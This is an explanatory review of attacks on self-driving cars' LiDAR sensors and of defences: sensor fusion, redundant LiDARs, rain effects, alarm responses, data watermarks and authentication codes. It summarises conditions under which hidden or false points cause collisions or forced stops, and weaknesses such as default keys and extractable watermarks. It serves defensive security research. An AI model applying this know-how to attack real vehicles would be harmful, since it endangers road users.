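The other attacks mostly failed at the distances that mattered for braking. From 30 mph the car needed about 15 m to brake, and between 15 and 20 m a second detector, YOLO v3, still found one of the altered signs 90% of the time. But when Wang and colleagues redesigned the patterns to allow for braking distance and the sign's apparent size, the violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points. The zero violation rate is therefore less reassuring than it first seemed, because earlier attackers had optimised for the wrong thing.

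### What has to hold for a collision

The 2025 survey by Zhang and colleagues gives the fullest account of these steps for LiDAR. For each published attack, they drew a graph that runs from the attacker's action, through the errors in each part of the software, to the physical result, with a condition attached to every link. They graded each error by how precisely the attacker controls it, how continuous it is and how close to the car it appears.

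Hiding an object from LiDAR can cause a collision only if the object's points stay missing for long enough, the removal happens close to the car, and the car's fusion system relies most on LiDAR. Tracking software tolerates occasional missed detections, and a camera can still detect the object if the system gives it enough weight. All three conditions held for the vehicle that drove into the mock car in the road tests, and the third held because its software used only LiDAR to detect obstacles.

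A false object does not have to appear continuously, because the same tracking software bridges the gaps between its appearances. To cause hard braking, however, it must appear close ahead, where a real object returns so many points that it is hard to imitate. Zhang and colleagues consider a moving false car farther away more feasible, because the software that predicts other vehicles' paths may predict that it will cut in.

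Real driving software also contains rules that laboratory versions leave out. Apollo, for example, uses its learned motion predictor only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. It may make no prediction for an object that barely moves. An attack that fools the predictor when it is tested alone may therefore have no effect on Apollo.

These graphs record expert judgement and contain no probabilities. Two experts drew each one independently, then agreed on a version. Fifteen security researchers then checked graphs for papers they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated them correct or largely correct on each point, but only 53% approved of how the graphs handle uncertainty. The three conditions are well argued but have no measured thresholds for how long or how close.

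### Do more sensors protect the car?

The usual answer to these attacks is fusion, which combines data from a car's cameras, radar and several LiDARs. Zhang and colleagues agree that fusion makes it harder to attack a car through one sensor, and they cite benchmarks that support this. But researchers had tested only 4 of the 59 attacks on detection or positioning in Zhang's survey against a system with fusion. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 attack studies and found that 16 proposed fusion as a defence, often without testing whether it would stop the attack in question.

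Cameras help most when they measure something the attacker has not falsified. In the 2023 tampering tests by Hallyburton and colleagues, the design that also estimated distance from camera images resisted a phantom object far better than ordinary camera-LiDAR fusion did.

An attacker might instead deceive both the camera and the LiDAR. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, added matching false objects to the camera image and the point cloud in 400 KITTI scenes. The detector, PointPillars, reported 85.5% of the false objects (88% of the cars and 83% of the pedestrians). They present this as evidence that matching false data in both sensors defeats fusion, but they report no comparison run with the false points alone. Sun and colleagues had already fooled PointPillars more than 80% of the time using only LiDAR points, so the 85.5% may be weak evidence that the false camera images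 helped. Khan and Hasan also edited the data directly, without physically projecting images or injecting points.

Fusion also depends on data from the different sensors arriving at the same time. When Zhang and colleagues delayed the LiDAR data by one second in a recorded scene, a widely used fusion detector missed a vehicle 10 m ahead.

The evidence for extra LiDARs is more encouraging. *Effects of Redundant LiDAR Sensors on Object Hiding Attacks* (Lee, Flinchbaugh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Southern Methodist University (SMU) in Dallas, simulated a car with one, two or three VLP-16 sensors in a virtual district of Tokyo. Autoware merges the points from all the sensors before it looks for objects, so an unaffected sensor can supply points that an attacked one has lost. The study tested two attacks on 3,115 scenes: one moved up to 400 of an object's points by one to three metres,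 and the other deleted every point in a sector up to 40° wide, as the blind-zone attack does.

| Attack on vehicles, at full strength | Fall in success with two LiDARs | Fall in success with three LiDARs |
|---|---|---|
| Points moved | About 75% | About 83% |
| Sector deleted | About 65% | About 83% |

With 400 points moved, the detector found about 30% of vehicles using one LiDAR and over 99% using two or three. These rates would imply a larger fall in attack success than the table gives, so the figures are not quite consistent, though both show the attack succeeding less often with more LiDARs. The pedestrian results are nearly useless because, with one LiDAR, the detector found fewer than 5% of pedestrians even without an attack.

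Lee and colleagues attacked only the central sensor, and their extra sensors covered almost all of its view. A production car's LiDARs may overlap only in part, and redundancy can't protect an object that only one sensor sees. In the two-sensor version, the LiDARs were 7 cm apart, so one laser beam might reach both. The result supports redundancy against an attacker who reaches one sensor, but it doesn't show what happens when many randomly placed points from one LiDAR mix with good data from another.

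Radar is the least tested of the three. It works in bad weather and measures speed directly, but its angular resolution is coarse, so it should be better at confirming that something is ahead than at showing what it is. But Khan and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which physical objects interfered with camera, LiDAR and radar at once.

### Rain

Nearly all of these experiments assumed dry weather. Capraru, Lupu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving*, examined what rain changes. Drops scatter and absorb the pulse on its way out and back, so the echo from a surface at distance $z$ metres, in rain of $R$ millimetres an hour, has power

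$$P \propto \frac{\rho}{z^2}\,e^{-2\alpha z},\qquad \alpha = 0.01\,R^{0.6}$$

where $\rho$ is the surface's reflectivity. By this formula, an echo from 20 m keeps about 35% of its dry strength in light rain (5 mm/h) and about 5% in heavy rain (30 mm/h). A wet road also behaves like a mirror and throws the light forward, much as the reflective sheet did in Shadow Hack. In one comparison, heavy rain removed more than 90% of the road's points beyond 12 m.

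The group simulated a false car of at most 20 points at one-metre steps from 10 to 24 m, with two sensors and four levels of rain, again using PointPillars as the detector. For the VLP-16, the table shows the share of positions at which the detector was more than 85% confident, with a real car and no attack for comparison.

| Rain | False car, 15–19 m | Real car, 15–19 m | False car, 20–24 m | Real car, 20–24 m |
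|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 40% | 20% |
| 5 mm/h | 100% | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| 15 mm/h | 80% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 mm/h | 60% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Rain lowered the detector's confidence in the real car faster than in the false one, so at 15 to 19 m its confidence in the false car was higher, although rain did not make the false car more convincing overall. Rain also let the attacker use fewer points, as Capraru and colleagues stress, but only beyond 20 m, where a real car in heavy rain returned between 0 and 19 points. Twenty points were enough in dry weather too. Each percentage is based on only five positions. Rain also hampers the attacker by shortening the distance at which they can pick up the sensor's pulses.

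The effect on defences may matter more. Several consistency checks look for laser beams that pass through a false car, or for the missing shadow behind it, and both need points on the road. On a wet road those points are missing, so a false car seems to cast a shadow. In Capraru and colleagues' earlier work, at most 10% of the points around a false car 10 m or more away lay behind it, while the beam check tolerates 70% or more for real cars. Rain also affects checks that compare successive scans. The number of points on a car 13 m away can vary between 50 and 100 as the rain changes, so a strict check raises false alarms and a loose one misses false cars.

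The simulator did not model wet roads, so these findings about defences come from separate experiments by the same group, some of them not yet published. The group's statements about fog, snow and dust are expectations based on the physics.

### What is on record

Researchers carried out the LiDAR attacks described so far and took precautions. Sato and colleagues, for example, tested at night on a private road and kept other people off it. The surveys by Khan and Zhang cover research papers, not police, insurance or accident files, so they cannot show whether anyone has maliciously attacked the LiDAR of a car in public service.

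Crash statistics also neither establish nor rule out a malicious attack on a car in public service. Khan and colleagues cite 617 crashes involving automated vehicles that the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, recorded between July 2021 and May 2024. That total does not separate attacks from ordinary faults, and it would exclude any attack that only made a car stop. Some attacks would also be hard to recognise afterwards. When malware shut down a LiDAR in the 2026 experiment, the vehicle's health report looked like one from a normal failure.

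### After the alarm

After a defence detects an attack, the car is still on the road with an unreliable sensor. It can delete the suspicious points, rely on its other sensors, slow down, stop, or call on a human operator.

Deleting the suspect points is the least disruptive choice, but if the alarm is wrong, this removes a real object from the car's view. Switching to the other sensors works only if the car can drive with those alone. Another approach is to check the planned manoeuvre and correct it if it breaks a safety rule. Zhang and colleagues judge this broadly applicable but effective mainly against large or persistent errors.

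Slowing down greatly shortens a car's stopping distance. With half a second to react and braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 28 m to stop from 60 km/h and about 9 m from 30 km/h. If a pedestrian reappears 20 m ahead, the car can stop in time from 30 km/h but not from 60 km/h.

An attacker may want a car to stop, even though stopping seems cautious. *On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) classifies forcing a vehicle to fall back on its human operators as an attack on availability, the system's ability to keep working. A stationary car can block a junction or an ambulance, or cause a crash. In simulations by Yahia and colleagues, a car braked for a mirror image and the car behind hit it. Zhang and colleagues list false objects placed beside the road to keep a car stationary among the attacks that researchers have yet to explore.

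If a car stops at every alarm, an attacker's job is easier. The attacker no longer needs to create a convincing false car, because crude interference that the defence always detects is enough to stop the real one. A more sensitive defence then stops the car more often. False alarms also stop cars when nobody is attacking. At one false alarm per thousand hours of driving, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would make ten needless stops a day.

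A graded response looks better. The car could slow at the first alarm, check its other sensors, and pull out of traffic only if the alarm persists. An attacker could still set off alarms to slow cars down, but a slower car has more time to check again and does less damage if it is wrong.

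## What a data watermark is, and what it can prove

A data watermark is one proposed way for a car to detect tampering with a LiDAR scan. The sensor moves the points very slightly before sending them, so that the shifts encode a secret message. The driving computer also has the message, so it can read the shifts back and treat a mismatch as a sign that someone changed the scan on the way.

### Hiding a message in the points

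The simplest watermark overwrites the last binary digit of each number in the data. Changalvala (2021), in *Sensor Data Integrity Verification for Real-time and Resource Constrained Systems*, applied this method to a sound recording and a photograph and found no perceptible difference. It would also work on the distances that LiDAR measures.

Hesai's *Pandar128E3X User Manual* (2023) describes a 128-beam LiDAR that stores distances in steps of 4 mm, so a surface 40 m away has the value 10,000. If even values stand for 0 and odd values for 1, the sensor can embed a 1 by changing 10,000 to 10,001, which moves the point by 4 mm, or a 0 by leaving the value unchanged. A random message moves about half the points by 4 mm, which hardly matters if the scanner is accurate to 2 cm. The computer extracts the message by checking whether each stored value is odd or even.

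An attacker who inserts false distances without knowing the message has a 50% chance of getting each bit right. A single false point therefore goes undetected half the time, but the 72 points of a false car at 40 m would all match only once in $2^{72}$ (about $5\times10^{21}$) attempts.

Extraction is blind here, meaning the computer doesn't need the original scan. A non-blind watermark would be pointless in a car, because a link that could deliver the original safely would make the watermark unnecessary.

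The mark should also be imperceptible. In a photograph, this means people cannot see it. For LiDAR, it means the object detector should give nearly the same result with or without the mark. Marazzi and colleagues check this by comparing the detector's boxes for both versions of a scan. Larger shifts survive noise and rounding better but distort the scan more.

Because each point carries its own bit, mismatches appear only where the data has changed, so the computer can distrust only that part of the scan. A deleted point carries no bit, so a watermark also needs a rule for gaps. If the check skips them, an attacker can delete a car from the scan without causing a mismatch.

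The message has to be unpredictable. Marazzi and colleagues generate it with the method that authenticator apps use for login codes. The sensor and the computer each feed a shared secret key and the current time into a cryptographic hash function, which turns them into bits that look random. Both get the same bits without sending them, and nobody without the key can compute them. The message should change at least once per scan, which means at least every 0.1 seconds at ten scans a second. The two clocks must therefore agree closely, or untouched scans will fail the check.

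### Marks that should break and marks that should last

This kind of watermark is fragile, meaning that even a small change damages it, and the damage is the evidence of tampering. A semi-fragile mark tolerates noise up to a chosen level. Changalvala uses a semi-fragile mark for LiDAR but expects little noise on a car's Ethernet, so the tolerance probably matters more where legitimate software rounds or compresses the points. Tolerance also lets an attacker move points slightly without setting off an alarm, although shifts that small should rarely matter.

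Robust watermarks have the opposite purpose. *PointNCBW* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a watermark meant to protect published collections of point clouds from companies that train models on them without permission. The owner alters some of the point clouds before releasing the collection. A model trained on it works normally, except that it tends to misclassify one kind of object when a pattern chosen by the owner appears. The owner can test a suspect model for this behaviour by querying it, without seeing how it works inside.

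Wei and colleagues tested whether their mark, PointNCBW, resists removal, because an ownership mark is useless if the first edit breaks it. To detect tampering, a self-driving car needs a mark that does break when someone deletes a pedestrian from a scan. PointNCBW gives evidence of who used the data, but it cannot show whether a particular scan has changed.

Several other techniques protect data too, but a successful check means something different for each:

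| Technique | Who holds the secret | What a successful check shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile watermark | Sender and receiver | The points have probably not changed since marking |
| Robust ownership mark | The owner | Someone used the owner's data |
| Checksum | Nobody | The data probably has no accidental errors |
| Message authentication code | Sender and receiver | The data has not changed, and someone with the key produced it |
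| Digital signature | Only the sender | The data has not changed, and the sender produced it |

Encryption hides the content of data, but on its own it does not reliably show whether someone has changed it. With some ciphers, altered data still decrypts, but to something different. Systems that need both secrecy and integrity therefore usually add an authentication code.

### When an intact mark means a true scan

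The argument for trusting a marked scan has five premises:

1. The scan was true when the sensor marked it.
2. Only the sensor and the computer know the secret.
3. Any alteration that matters breaks the mark.
4. The check finishes before the car acts on the scan.
5. An alarm leads to a safe response.

If all five conditions hold, the car should not act dangerously on a falsified scan. Most attacks in the LiDAR literature violate the first condition. The sensor watermarks a laser spoofer's false points, or a phantom car produced by a mirror, along with the genuine points.

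Changalvala's dissertation sorts attacks by whether they use the signal that the sensor is built to measure (the "regular channel"), the link that carries its output, or some other physical effect on the sensor. Changalvala acknowledges that the LiDAR watermark covers only the link and is "unable to detect regular-channel attacks". The dissertation suggests that random probing and similar processing could stop those attacks, but this now looks optimistic, because flooding removed points even from sensors that vary the timing of their pulses.

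Malware inside the sensor also breaks the first premise if it changes the points before the marking step. If it acts later, it threatens the second premise, because it runs on the same device as the key and may be able to use the key. Attestation, which proves what code the sensor is running, would help here, but a better watermark would not.

Keeping the key secret doesn't protect the message if attackers can read the message from the marked scan. In the odd-and-even example, anyone who knows the rule can do this, and Changalvala acknowledges that marks of this type are easy to extract and remove. The basic version of the LiDAR watermark has a related weakness, because its points sit in a regular pattern that reveals how the sensor placed them. Changalvala's improved version adds pseudo-random offsets, which the sensor and the computer agree on through a cryptographic exchange.

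In the schemes of both Changalvala and Marazzi, the message does not depend on where the points are, so an attacker who learns it could in principle put it into a different scan. A message authentication code depends on every bit of the data as well as the key, so a tag copied from a genuine packet does not match a false one.

The third premise is also weaker for a watermark than for an authentication code. In the odd-and-even example, a point that moves by any even number of steps keeps its bit, whether it moves 8 mm or 8 m. Real schemes detect more changes, but Marazzi's scheme still missed 4 of 68 deleted objects in a test. With a 64-bit authentication code, an attacker guessing the tag for an altered packet would succeed about once in $1.8\times10^{19}$ attempts.

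Replay attacks show that the list needs another premise, that the scan is recent. A watermark can expose an old scan only if its message changes over time. Changalvala's first LiDAR tests used the same repeating message throughout, so an old scan would carry it too. With Marazzi's time-based message, a scan from half a minute ago has the wrong bits. Much shorter delays could still go undetected if the computer allows for small differences between the clocks.

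Taken together, the premises determine which attacks a data watermark covers:

| Attack | Does the watermark detect it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Laser spoofing | No | The sensor marks the false points |
| Mirrors, dark surfaces and shaped objects | No | The sensor marks a misleading scene |
| Malware in the sensor | Usually not | It can act before the marking step, or may be able to use the key |
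| Points added, moved or deleted on the network | Usually | The change damages the mark |
| A wholly invented scan | Yes, if the message stays secret | The attacker does not know what to embed |
| Replay | Only with a message that changes over time | An old scan carries an old message |
| Cutting off the data | Not applicable | The computer can notice that scans have stopped |

A message authentication code that covers a counter or a time stamp can prove the same things as a data watermark, except that it detects changes made on the network almost without fail.

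The last two premises depend on the car as well as the watermark. Marazzi and colleagues set a time limit of 0.1 seconds per scan, since a slower check would fall further behind with every scan. The computer could start planning during the check, but it would have to be able to cancel a manoeuvre if the scan failed.

The response to an alarm is harder to design, because an attacker who only wants to stop the car can set off the alarm by damaging the mark. Changalvala criticises encryption because an attacker can invalidate a whole transmission with one small change. A fragile watermark has the same problem, since it is meant to break when the data changes. Locating the damage reduces the problem, provided that the car treats the damaged area as unknown instead of as free space.

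### A watermark or an authentication code?

Authentication codes are older and better understood than watermarks, so a watermark needs some advantage over them. Changalvala and Marazzi argue that a watermark is quick to check, takes up no bandwidth, and shows where the damage is. Changalvala also argues that it avoids much of the work of managing keys.

Changalvala argues that watermarking saves time because a car can use marked points straight away, but must first decrypt encrypted data or remove an authentication code. This is true of encryption, but an authentication code leaves the points readable and adds only a short tag, so the computer can look for objects and check the tag at the same time.

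Embedding a watermark does delay the data, because the sensor has to move the points before it can send them. On Marazzi's laptop, embedding took 39 milliseconds per scan on average and extraction took 32. An ordinary laptop processor can hash several hundred megabytes a second with SHA-256, the hash function in Hesai's authentication code, so a 1.9-megabyte scan would take only a few milliseconds. The comparison is rough, since research code is rarely written for speed, but it doesn't suggest that the watermark is faster.

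The bandwidth argument is strong for some sensors. A message on the classic CAN bus holds only 8 bytes. One standard format for authenticated messages adds a 24-bit tag and an 8-bit counter, which together take up half the message, so the sensor would have to send twice as many messages. Changalvala also developed a watermark for radar data on such links.

Bandwidth is a weak reason to leave authentication codes out of LiDAR data, which travels over Ethernet. Going by the field sizes in Hesai's manual, a packet with all the standard fields holds 861 bytes of data, and the optional authentication code adds 32 bytes, or 3.7%. At 36,000 packets a second, the sensor's rate at its default settings, the codes use about 9 megabits a second, less than 1% of a gigabit link.

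Hesai computes an authentication code for each packet. At the default settings, a packet covers a single round of firing, with at most one direction for each of the 128 beams, so a failed code shows fairly precisely in which directions the data has changed. Marazzi and colleagues write that an authentication code cannot identify the region under attack, but that applies to a single code for a whole scan. A failed packet code doesn't show whether the false points are near or far, or which beam they came from. A watermark with a bit in every point could do better, but a car probably doesn't need that extra precision, since an attacker who deletes an object leaves several neighbouring packets with failed codes anyway.

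A secure watermark also requires key management. Changalvala objects that cryptography would require sensors to store keys in special hardware, which raises their price. But Marazzi's watermark needs a shared key and synchronised clocks, and Changalvala's improved version needs a cryptographic exchange when the sensor starts, so both must also store a secret safely.

Changalvala's best argument is that a watermark stays in the points when the car saves them to a recorder or uploads them for analysis, whereas software usually discards the tag after checking it. An investigator could then check a recording after a crash, provided that someone has kept the old keys and the recorder has stored the points exactly, because a fragile mark would not survive ordinary compression. Alternatively, the recorder could just store the tags with the data.

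An authentication code therefore looks like the better choice for live LiDAR data on Ethernet. A watermark makes more sense on a link with no spare room, or for data that must pass through equipment that strips out extra fields.

### What standards and sensor makers already offer

AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that publishes common standards for vehicle software, already has a method for authenticating messages inside a car. Its *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* (2024) describes the method, known as SecOC. The sender computes a tag from the message, an identifier, a secret key and a freshness value, such as a counter that goes up with each message. The receiver repeats the calculation and compares the tags. Without the freshness value, an old message would still have a valid tag if an attacker sent it again.

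SecOC also supports digital signatures, but AUTOSAR assumes that most systems will use authentication codes, which achieve the same security with much smaller keys. The sender can shorten a code to save space, but not a signature. AUTOSAR recommends keys of at least 128 bits and cites NIST guidance that codes of 64 bits or more generally protect well enough against guessing. With a 24-bit code, a guess has about a 1 in 17 million chance of succeeding.

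If a freshness check uses counters and the sender's and receiver's counters drift apart, the receiver can reject genuine messages until they agree again. *Extending AUTOSAR's Counter-based Solution for Freshness of Authenticated Messages in Vehicles* proposes a format that restores agreement faster when messages carry only part of the counter. A watermark with a time-based message has a similar problem if the sender's and receiver's clocks drift apart.

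MACsec protects Ethernet one link at a time. Each device checks the data from its neighbour and protects it again before passing it on. (The "MAC" in the name stands for "media access control", not for an authentication code.) A compromised switch between the LiDAR and the computer could therefore change the points without MACsec detecting it. A SecOC tag that only the LiDAR and the computer can compute would reveal the change. Microchip's *How MACsec Protects the Vehicles of the Future* notes that cables shared by several devices complicate authentication and the handling of keys, and a car also has to start up quickly.

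Regulators have begun to treat sensor data as a security matter, without prescribing a technique. The European Union and other jurisdictions apply UN Regulation 155 when they approve new types of vehicle. According to MIPI Alliance's *Automotive Imaging Systems*, the regulation's example threats include unauthorised replacement sensors and manipulation of the information a sensor collects. MIPI, an industry body that sets standards for connecting cameras and other components, concludes that carmakers should protect image data from the sensor to the computer. That would deal with tampering, but not with lasers or mirrors, which also manipulate what a sensor collects.

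ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, sets out how to identify threats and manage risks over a vehicle's life. It doesn't prescribe a technology, so a carmaker could choose a watermark if its risk analysis justified it.

Some sensors already authenticate their data. The chipmaker onsemi sells image sensors for car cameras that add an authentication code to the video and prove their identity with certificates (Embedded Computing Design, *Understanding the Need for Cyber-Secure Image Sensors in ADAS*). The volume of LiDAR data should not be an obstacle, because *Data Authorisation and Validation in Autonomous Vehicles* (Alhabib and Yadav, 2024) puts a car's cameras at 20 to 40 megabytes a second and its LiDAR at 10 to 70.

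It is harder to establish what LiDAR makers do in practice. Manufacturers' documents use the word "signature" loosely. In Cepton's packets, it is a fixed four-byte label that shows the packet's type and proves nothing about its origin. The overview in Ouster's *Lidar Data* describes a packet made up of a header, columns of measurements and a footer. It does not mention an authentication tag, though the packet could still contain one.

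Hesai's "point cloud signature" is an authentication code, despite its name. It covers each packet's measurements, time stamp and sequence number, so a computer that tracks the sequence numbers can reject replayed packets. The packets also carry ordinary checksums, but an attacker can recompute those after changing the data. Firmware updates are always encrypted and signed, whereas the authentication code is off by default. Its default key is printed in the manual, and Hesai advises users to change it. The code protects against an attacker who has read the manual only if the carmaker has switched it on and set its own key.

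## Watermarks that round points to a grid

A mark that stores each bit as an odd or even distance value loses that bit as soon as an error shifts the value by one step. Quantization index modulation (QIM) puts more space between the positions that stand for 0 and 1, so the bit survives small errors. Chen and Wornell developed the method for marking music, images and video. *LiDAR Data Integrity Verification for Autonomous Vehicle* (Changalvala and Malik, 2019) adapted it to point clouds, and Changalvala's dissertation develops it further.

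### Two interleaved grids

Quantizing a number means rounding it to the nearest point on a grid. QIM uses a separate grid for each possible message. The sender rounds the number to the grid for 0 to hide a 0, or to the grid for 1 to hide a 1. The receiver finds the grid point closest to the number that arrived and checks which grid that point belongs to.

*Quantization Index Modulation* (Chen and Wornell, 2001) describes a trade-off between hiding many bits, changing the data little and surviving later errors. Doubling the spacing of the grids doubles the error the mark can tolerate, but also doubles the change to the data. The paper shows that quantization index modulation generally handles this trade-off better than overwriting the last digits. Most of its examples are marks that have to survive later errors, such as copyright notices, but it also lists tamper detection as a use.

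Changalvala and Malik divide space into cubes with sides of length $\Delta$ and replace all the points in a cube with a single point. They then shift that point by half a side, or not at all, along each of the three axes. Each axis carries one bit, so a point has eight possible positions and carries three bits. For one coordinate $x$ and one bit $m$, the marked value is

$$x' = \Delta\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{x}{\Delta}\right) \pm \frac{\Delta}{2}\,m$$

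Suppose the cubes are 8 cm wide and a point has $x = 1.03$ m. Dividing by 0.08 gives 12.875, which rounds to 13, and 13 × 8 cm is 1.04 m. If the bit is 0, the sensor sends 1.04 m. If the bit is 1, the formula gives 1.00 m with the minus sign or 1.08 m with the plus sign, and 1.00 m is closer to the original 1.03 m.

The computer reads the bit by counting half-steps of 4 cm and checking whether the count is odd:

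$$\hat m = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{2x'}{\Delta}\right) \bmod 2$$

A value of 1.00 m is 25 half-steps, which is odd, so the bit is 1. A value of 1.04 m is 26 half-steps, so the bit is 0. If an error turns 1.00 m into 1.015 m, the count still rounds to 25, but at 1.025 m it rounds to 26 and the bit is wrong. The mark therefore tolerates errors of up to $\Delta/4$, here 2 cm.

### What marking does to a scan

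Changalvala gives the average squared shift as $\Delta^2/12$ per coordinate. For 8 cm cubes, this is a typical shift of 2.3 cm along each axis, or 4 cm in space. Velodyne (2022) puts the range accuracy of its 64-beam sensor, the type used for KITTI's recordings, at about 2 cm, so the mark moves a point about twice as far as the sensor's own error typically does. An odd-and-even mark would need a much smaller shift, because the sensor records distance in 2 mm steps, according to Velodyne's *HDL-64E User's Manual*.

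Marking also thins out nearby objects. At 10 m, KITTI's points are about 3 cm apart along a beam, so two or three neighbours usually fall in the same 8 cm cube and merge. The back of a car 10 m away would keep roughly 420 of its 1,150 points. At 40 m, neighbouring points are 13 cm apart, so few merge.

The watermark also adds data unless the sensor already sends coordinates. The 64-beam sensor sends only two bytes of distance and one byte of brightness for each return. A marked point no longer lies exactly on its beam, so a distance alone can't describe it, and the sensor would have to send three coordinates. With positions 4 cm apart, covering the 160 by 160 by 35 m that KITTI's scans span takes 34 bits per point, instead of 16 for the distance.

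### Tests on recorded scans

To test whether the mark reveals tampering, Changalvala selected 67 of the first 1,000 scans in a KITTI training set, each showing a nearby car with nothing in front of it. The attack either copied a car's points to another place in the scan or deleted them. With no noise on the link, the check detected both kinds of attack without false alarms. About 2% of the bits in a tampered scan were wrong, compared with almost none in an untouched one.

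The check also located the tampering by drawing a box around the suspicious points. The corners of this box were less than 2 cm from those of the reference box. The reference box presumably enclosed the points that the attack had changed, because KITTI's own boxes enclose the whole car and a LiDAR detects only the sides that face it.

Changalvala chose these cases to make the results easy to inspect and argues that the method works on any scan, but distant or partly hidden cars would be a harder test because they have fewer points. According to Marazzi and colleagues, the original conference paper, *LiDAR Data Integrity Verification for Autonomous Vehicle Using 3D Data Hiding* (2019), reports successful detection but gives no rates.

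The effect on object detection is better documented. Changalvala ran the VoxelNet detector, trained on unmarked KITTI data, on 25 scans from KITTI's "easy" category. The scores below are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the detector misses cars or reports false ones. A detection counted only if its box overlapped the true one by at least 70%. Scores for the view from above ignore errors in height.

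| Side of the cubes | Precision in 3D | Precision seen from above |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 77.4 | 96.9 |
| 1 cm | 83.1 | 96.6 |
| 4 cm | 73.1 | 97.0 |
| 6 cm | 72.9 | 96.2 |
| 8 cm | 75.2 | 97.6 |
| 10 cm | 65.3 | 89.4 |
| 20 cm | 57.4 | 83.5 |
| 30 cm | 34.7 | 73.4 |
| 50 cm | 2.4 | 12.2 |

Changalvala concludes that steps of up to 8 cm do no significant harm. That is a fair reading, but the 3D scores are noisy. Marking with 1 cm cubes raised the score by almost six points, and moving points at random has no obvious reason to help a detector. With so few scans, a change of that size may be chance, so a real loss of a few points at 4 to 8 cm could go unnoticed. The drop from 8 to 10 cm is larger and appears in both columns.

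Another detector, 3D FCN, seemed to tolerate much larger cubes. In a single scan with one car, its predicted box stayed within 0.9 m of the true one for cubes of up to 30 cm, then jumped 17 m away at 35 cm. But 0.9 m is a large error for a car in the next lane, and one car is little evidence. Changalvala also noticed that detections of objects with only a few points changed even with 5 cm cubes. The tests did not cover pedestrians, who are only about six 8 cm cubes wide.

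### Three millimetres of noise

Changalvala also added random errors to the marked coordinates, like those a noisy link might cause, and counted how many untampered scans the check wrongly flagged. With 5 cm cubes and Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 cm, it flagged 95% of them. With uniform noise, in which every error up to a fixed maximum is equally likely, it flagged none when the maximum was 0.7 cm and all of them when it was 1.4 cm.

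The theoretical limit on the noise's standard deviation $\sigma$, when each point carries three bits, is

$$\sigma < \frac{\Delta}{4\sqrt{3}}$$

For 5 cm cubes, this limit is 0.72 cm. At that limit, the largest possible uniform error is 1.25 cm, which is exactly the $\Delta/4$ that a bit can tolerate. Gaussian noise has no maximum, and with a standard deviation of 0.3 cm, about one coordinate in 32,000 has an error above 1.25 cm. Changalvala puts a scan at about 30,000 occupied cubes, or 90,000 coordinates, so a scan would contain almost three wrong bits on average, and about 94% of scans would contain at least one.

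That is so close to the measured 95% that a single wrong bit was probably enough for the check to flag a scan. A rule that ignored isolated errors and looked for clusters should still detect a false car, because each false point has only a one in eight chance of carrying the right three bits.

Larger cubes tolerate more noise but reduce the object detector's precision. With 20 cm cubes, false alarms reached 94% of scans only at Gaussian noise of 1.2 cm, but VoxelNet's 3D precision had already fallen to 57.4. Marking fewer axes also increases noise tolerance. With 10 cm cubes, a mark along one axis tolerated uniform noise of 2.5 cm, compared with 1.4 cm for a mark along all three. Changalvala still prefers three axes, because a mark along one axis can miss changes along the others.

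### Cables and compression

The sensor's own measurement errors can't flip a watermark bit, because they occur before marking. Only errors between marking and checking can, and a digital link adds very few of them. *Why Automobiles are Like Data Centers on Wheels*, in Cabling Installation & Maintenance, explains that a single wrong bit can make an Ethernet receiver discard the whole frame. A coordinate therefore arrives either exactly as the sensor sent it or not at all.

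This makes the 95% false alarm rate less worrying than it looks, but it also means the noise tests do not cover the most likely fault, a lost packet. In Changalvala's basic version, the message repeatedly counts from 0 to 7, so the value the computer checks for at each point depends on the point's place in the sequence. Points lost with a packet could therefore look like points deleted by an attacker, unless the computer also tracks which packets have arrived.

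Lossy compression is a more realistic source of small errors. *Point Cloud Compression and Objective Quality Assessment* (2025) explains that the volume of LiDAR data strains a car's storage and wireless connections. A common way to shrink a scan is to round its coordinates to a coarser grid, which can also merge neighbouring points. *Octree-based Learned Point Cloud Geometry Compression* (2026) describes this rounding as suitable for LiDAR.

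Such rounding hardly affects detectors. *RENO* (2025), which presents a fast compression method, reports that the detector CenterPoint scored 65.64 on KITTI scans with 12-bit coordinates and 65.97 on the raw scans. But 12 bits provide only 4,096 positions. Over 160 m, these are at least 3.9 cm apart, so rounding can move a coordinate by almost 2 cm. A mark with 8 cm cubes would only just survive this. One with 5 cm cubes would lose about a third of its bits, so scans that are still usable for detection would fail the integrity check.

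A car could check the watermark before compressing the scan, but the compressed recording may lose the watermark. Changalvala lists compression among the conditions the scheme should withstand, but tested it only against random noise.

If nothing rounds the data in transit, there is little reason to use 8 cm cubes. Cubes of 1 cm would move points by about half a centimetre, merge few of them and still tolerate errors of 2.5 mm.

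### The radar version

*Radar Data Integrity Verification Using 2D QIM-Based Data Hiding* (Changalvala, Fedoruk and Malik, 2020) applied the method to a radar that sends a list of detected objects over the CAN bus. Each object has two coordinates, so it carries two bits.

In a simulation of a pedestrian walking in front of a car, software that combined radar and LiDAR data tracked the pedestrian about as well with the mark as without it, for steps of up to 5 cm. No untouched objects set off an alarm while the noise was at most a quarter of the step, but 61% did at a slightly higher noise level. These false alarm rates are per object, unlike those in the LiDAR tests, so the two sets are not comparable.

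The sensor and the computer derive the radar's hidden message from a GPS time stamp on the car's network, and they use no secret key. An attacker who learned the method could derive the same message, so the protection depends on keeping it secret.

### A grid that gives itself away

The regular pattern that rounding leaves in the LiDAR points can give away both the mark and the width of the cubes. Changalvala cites earlier work by Malik and others in which a fairly simple program recovered the step size of marked images every time. *Nonparametric steganalysis of QIM data hiding using approximate entropy* found that the regularity of an image can help show whether it contains a QIM message. (Steganalysis is the detection of hidden messages.)

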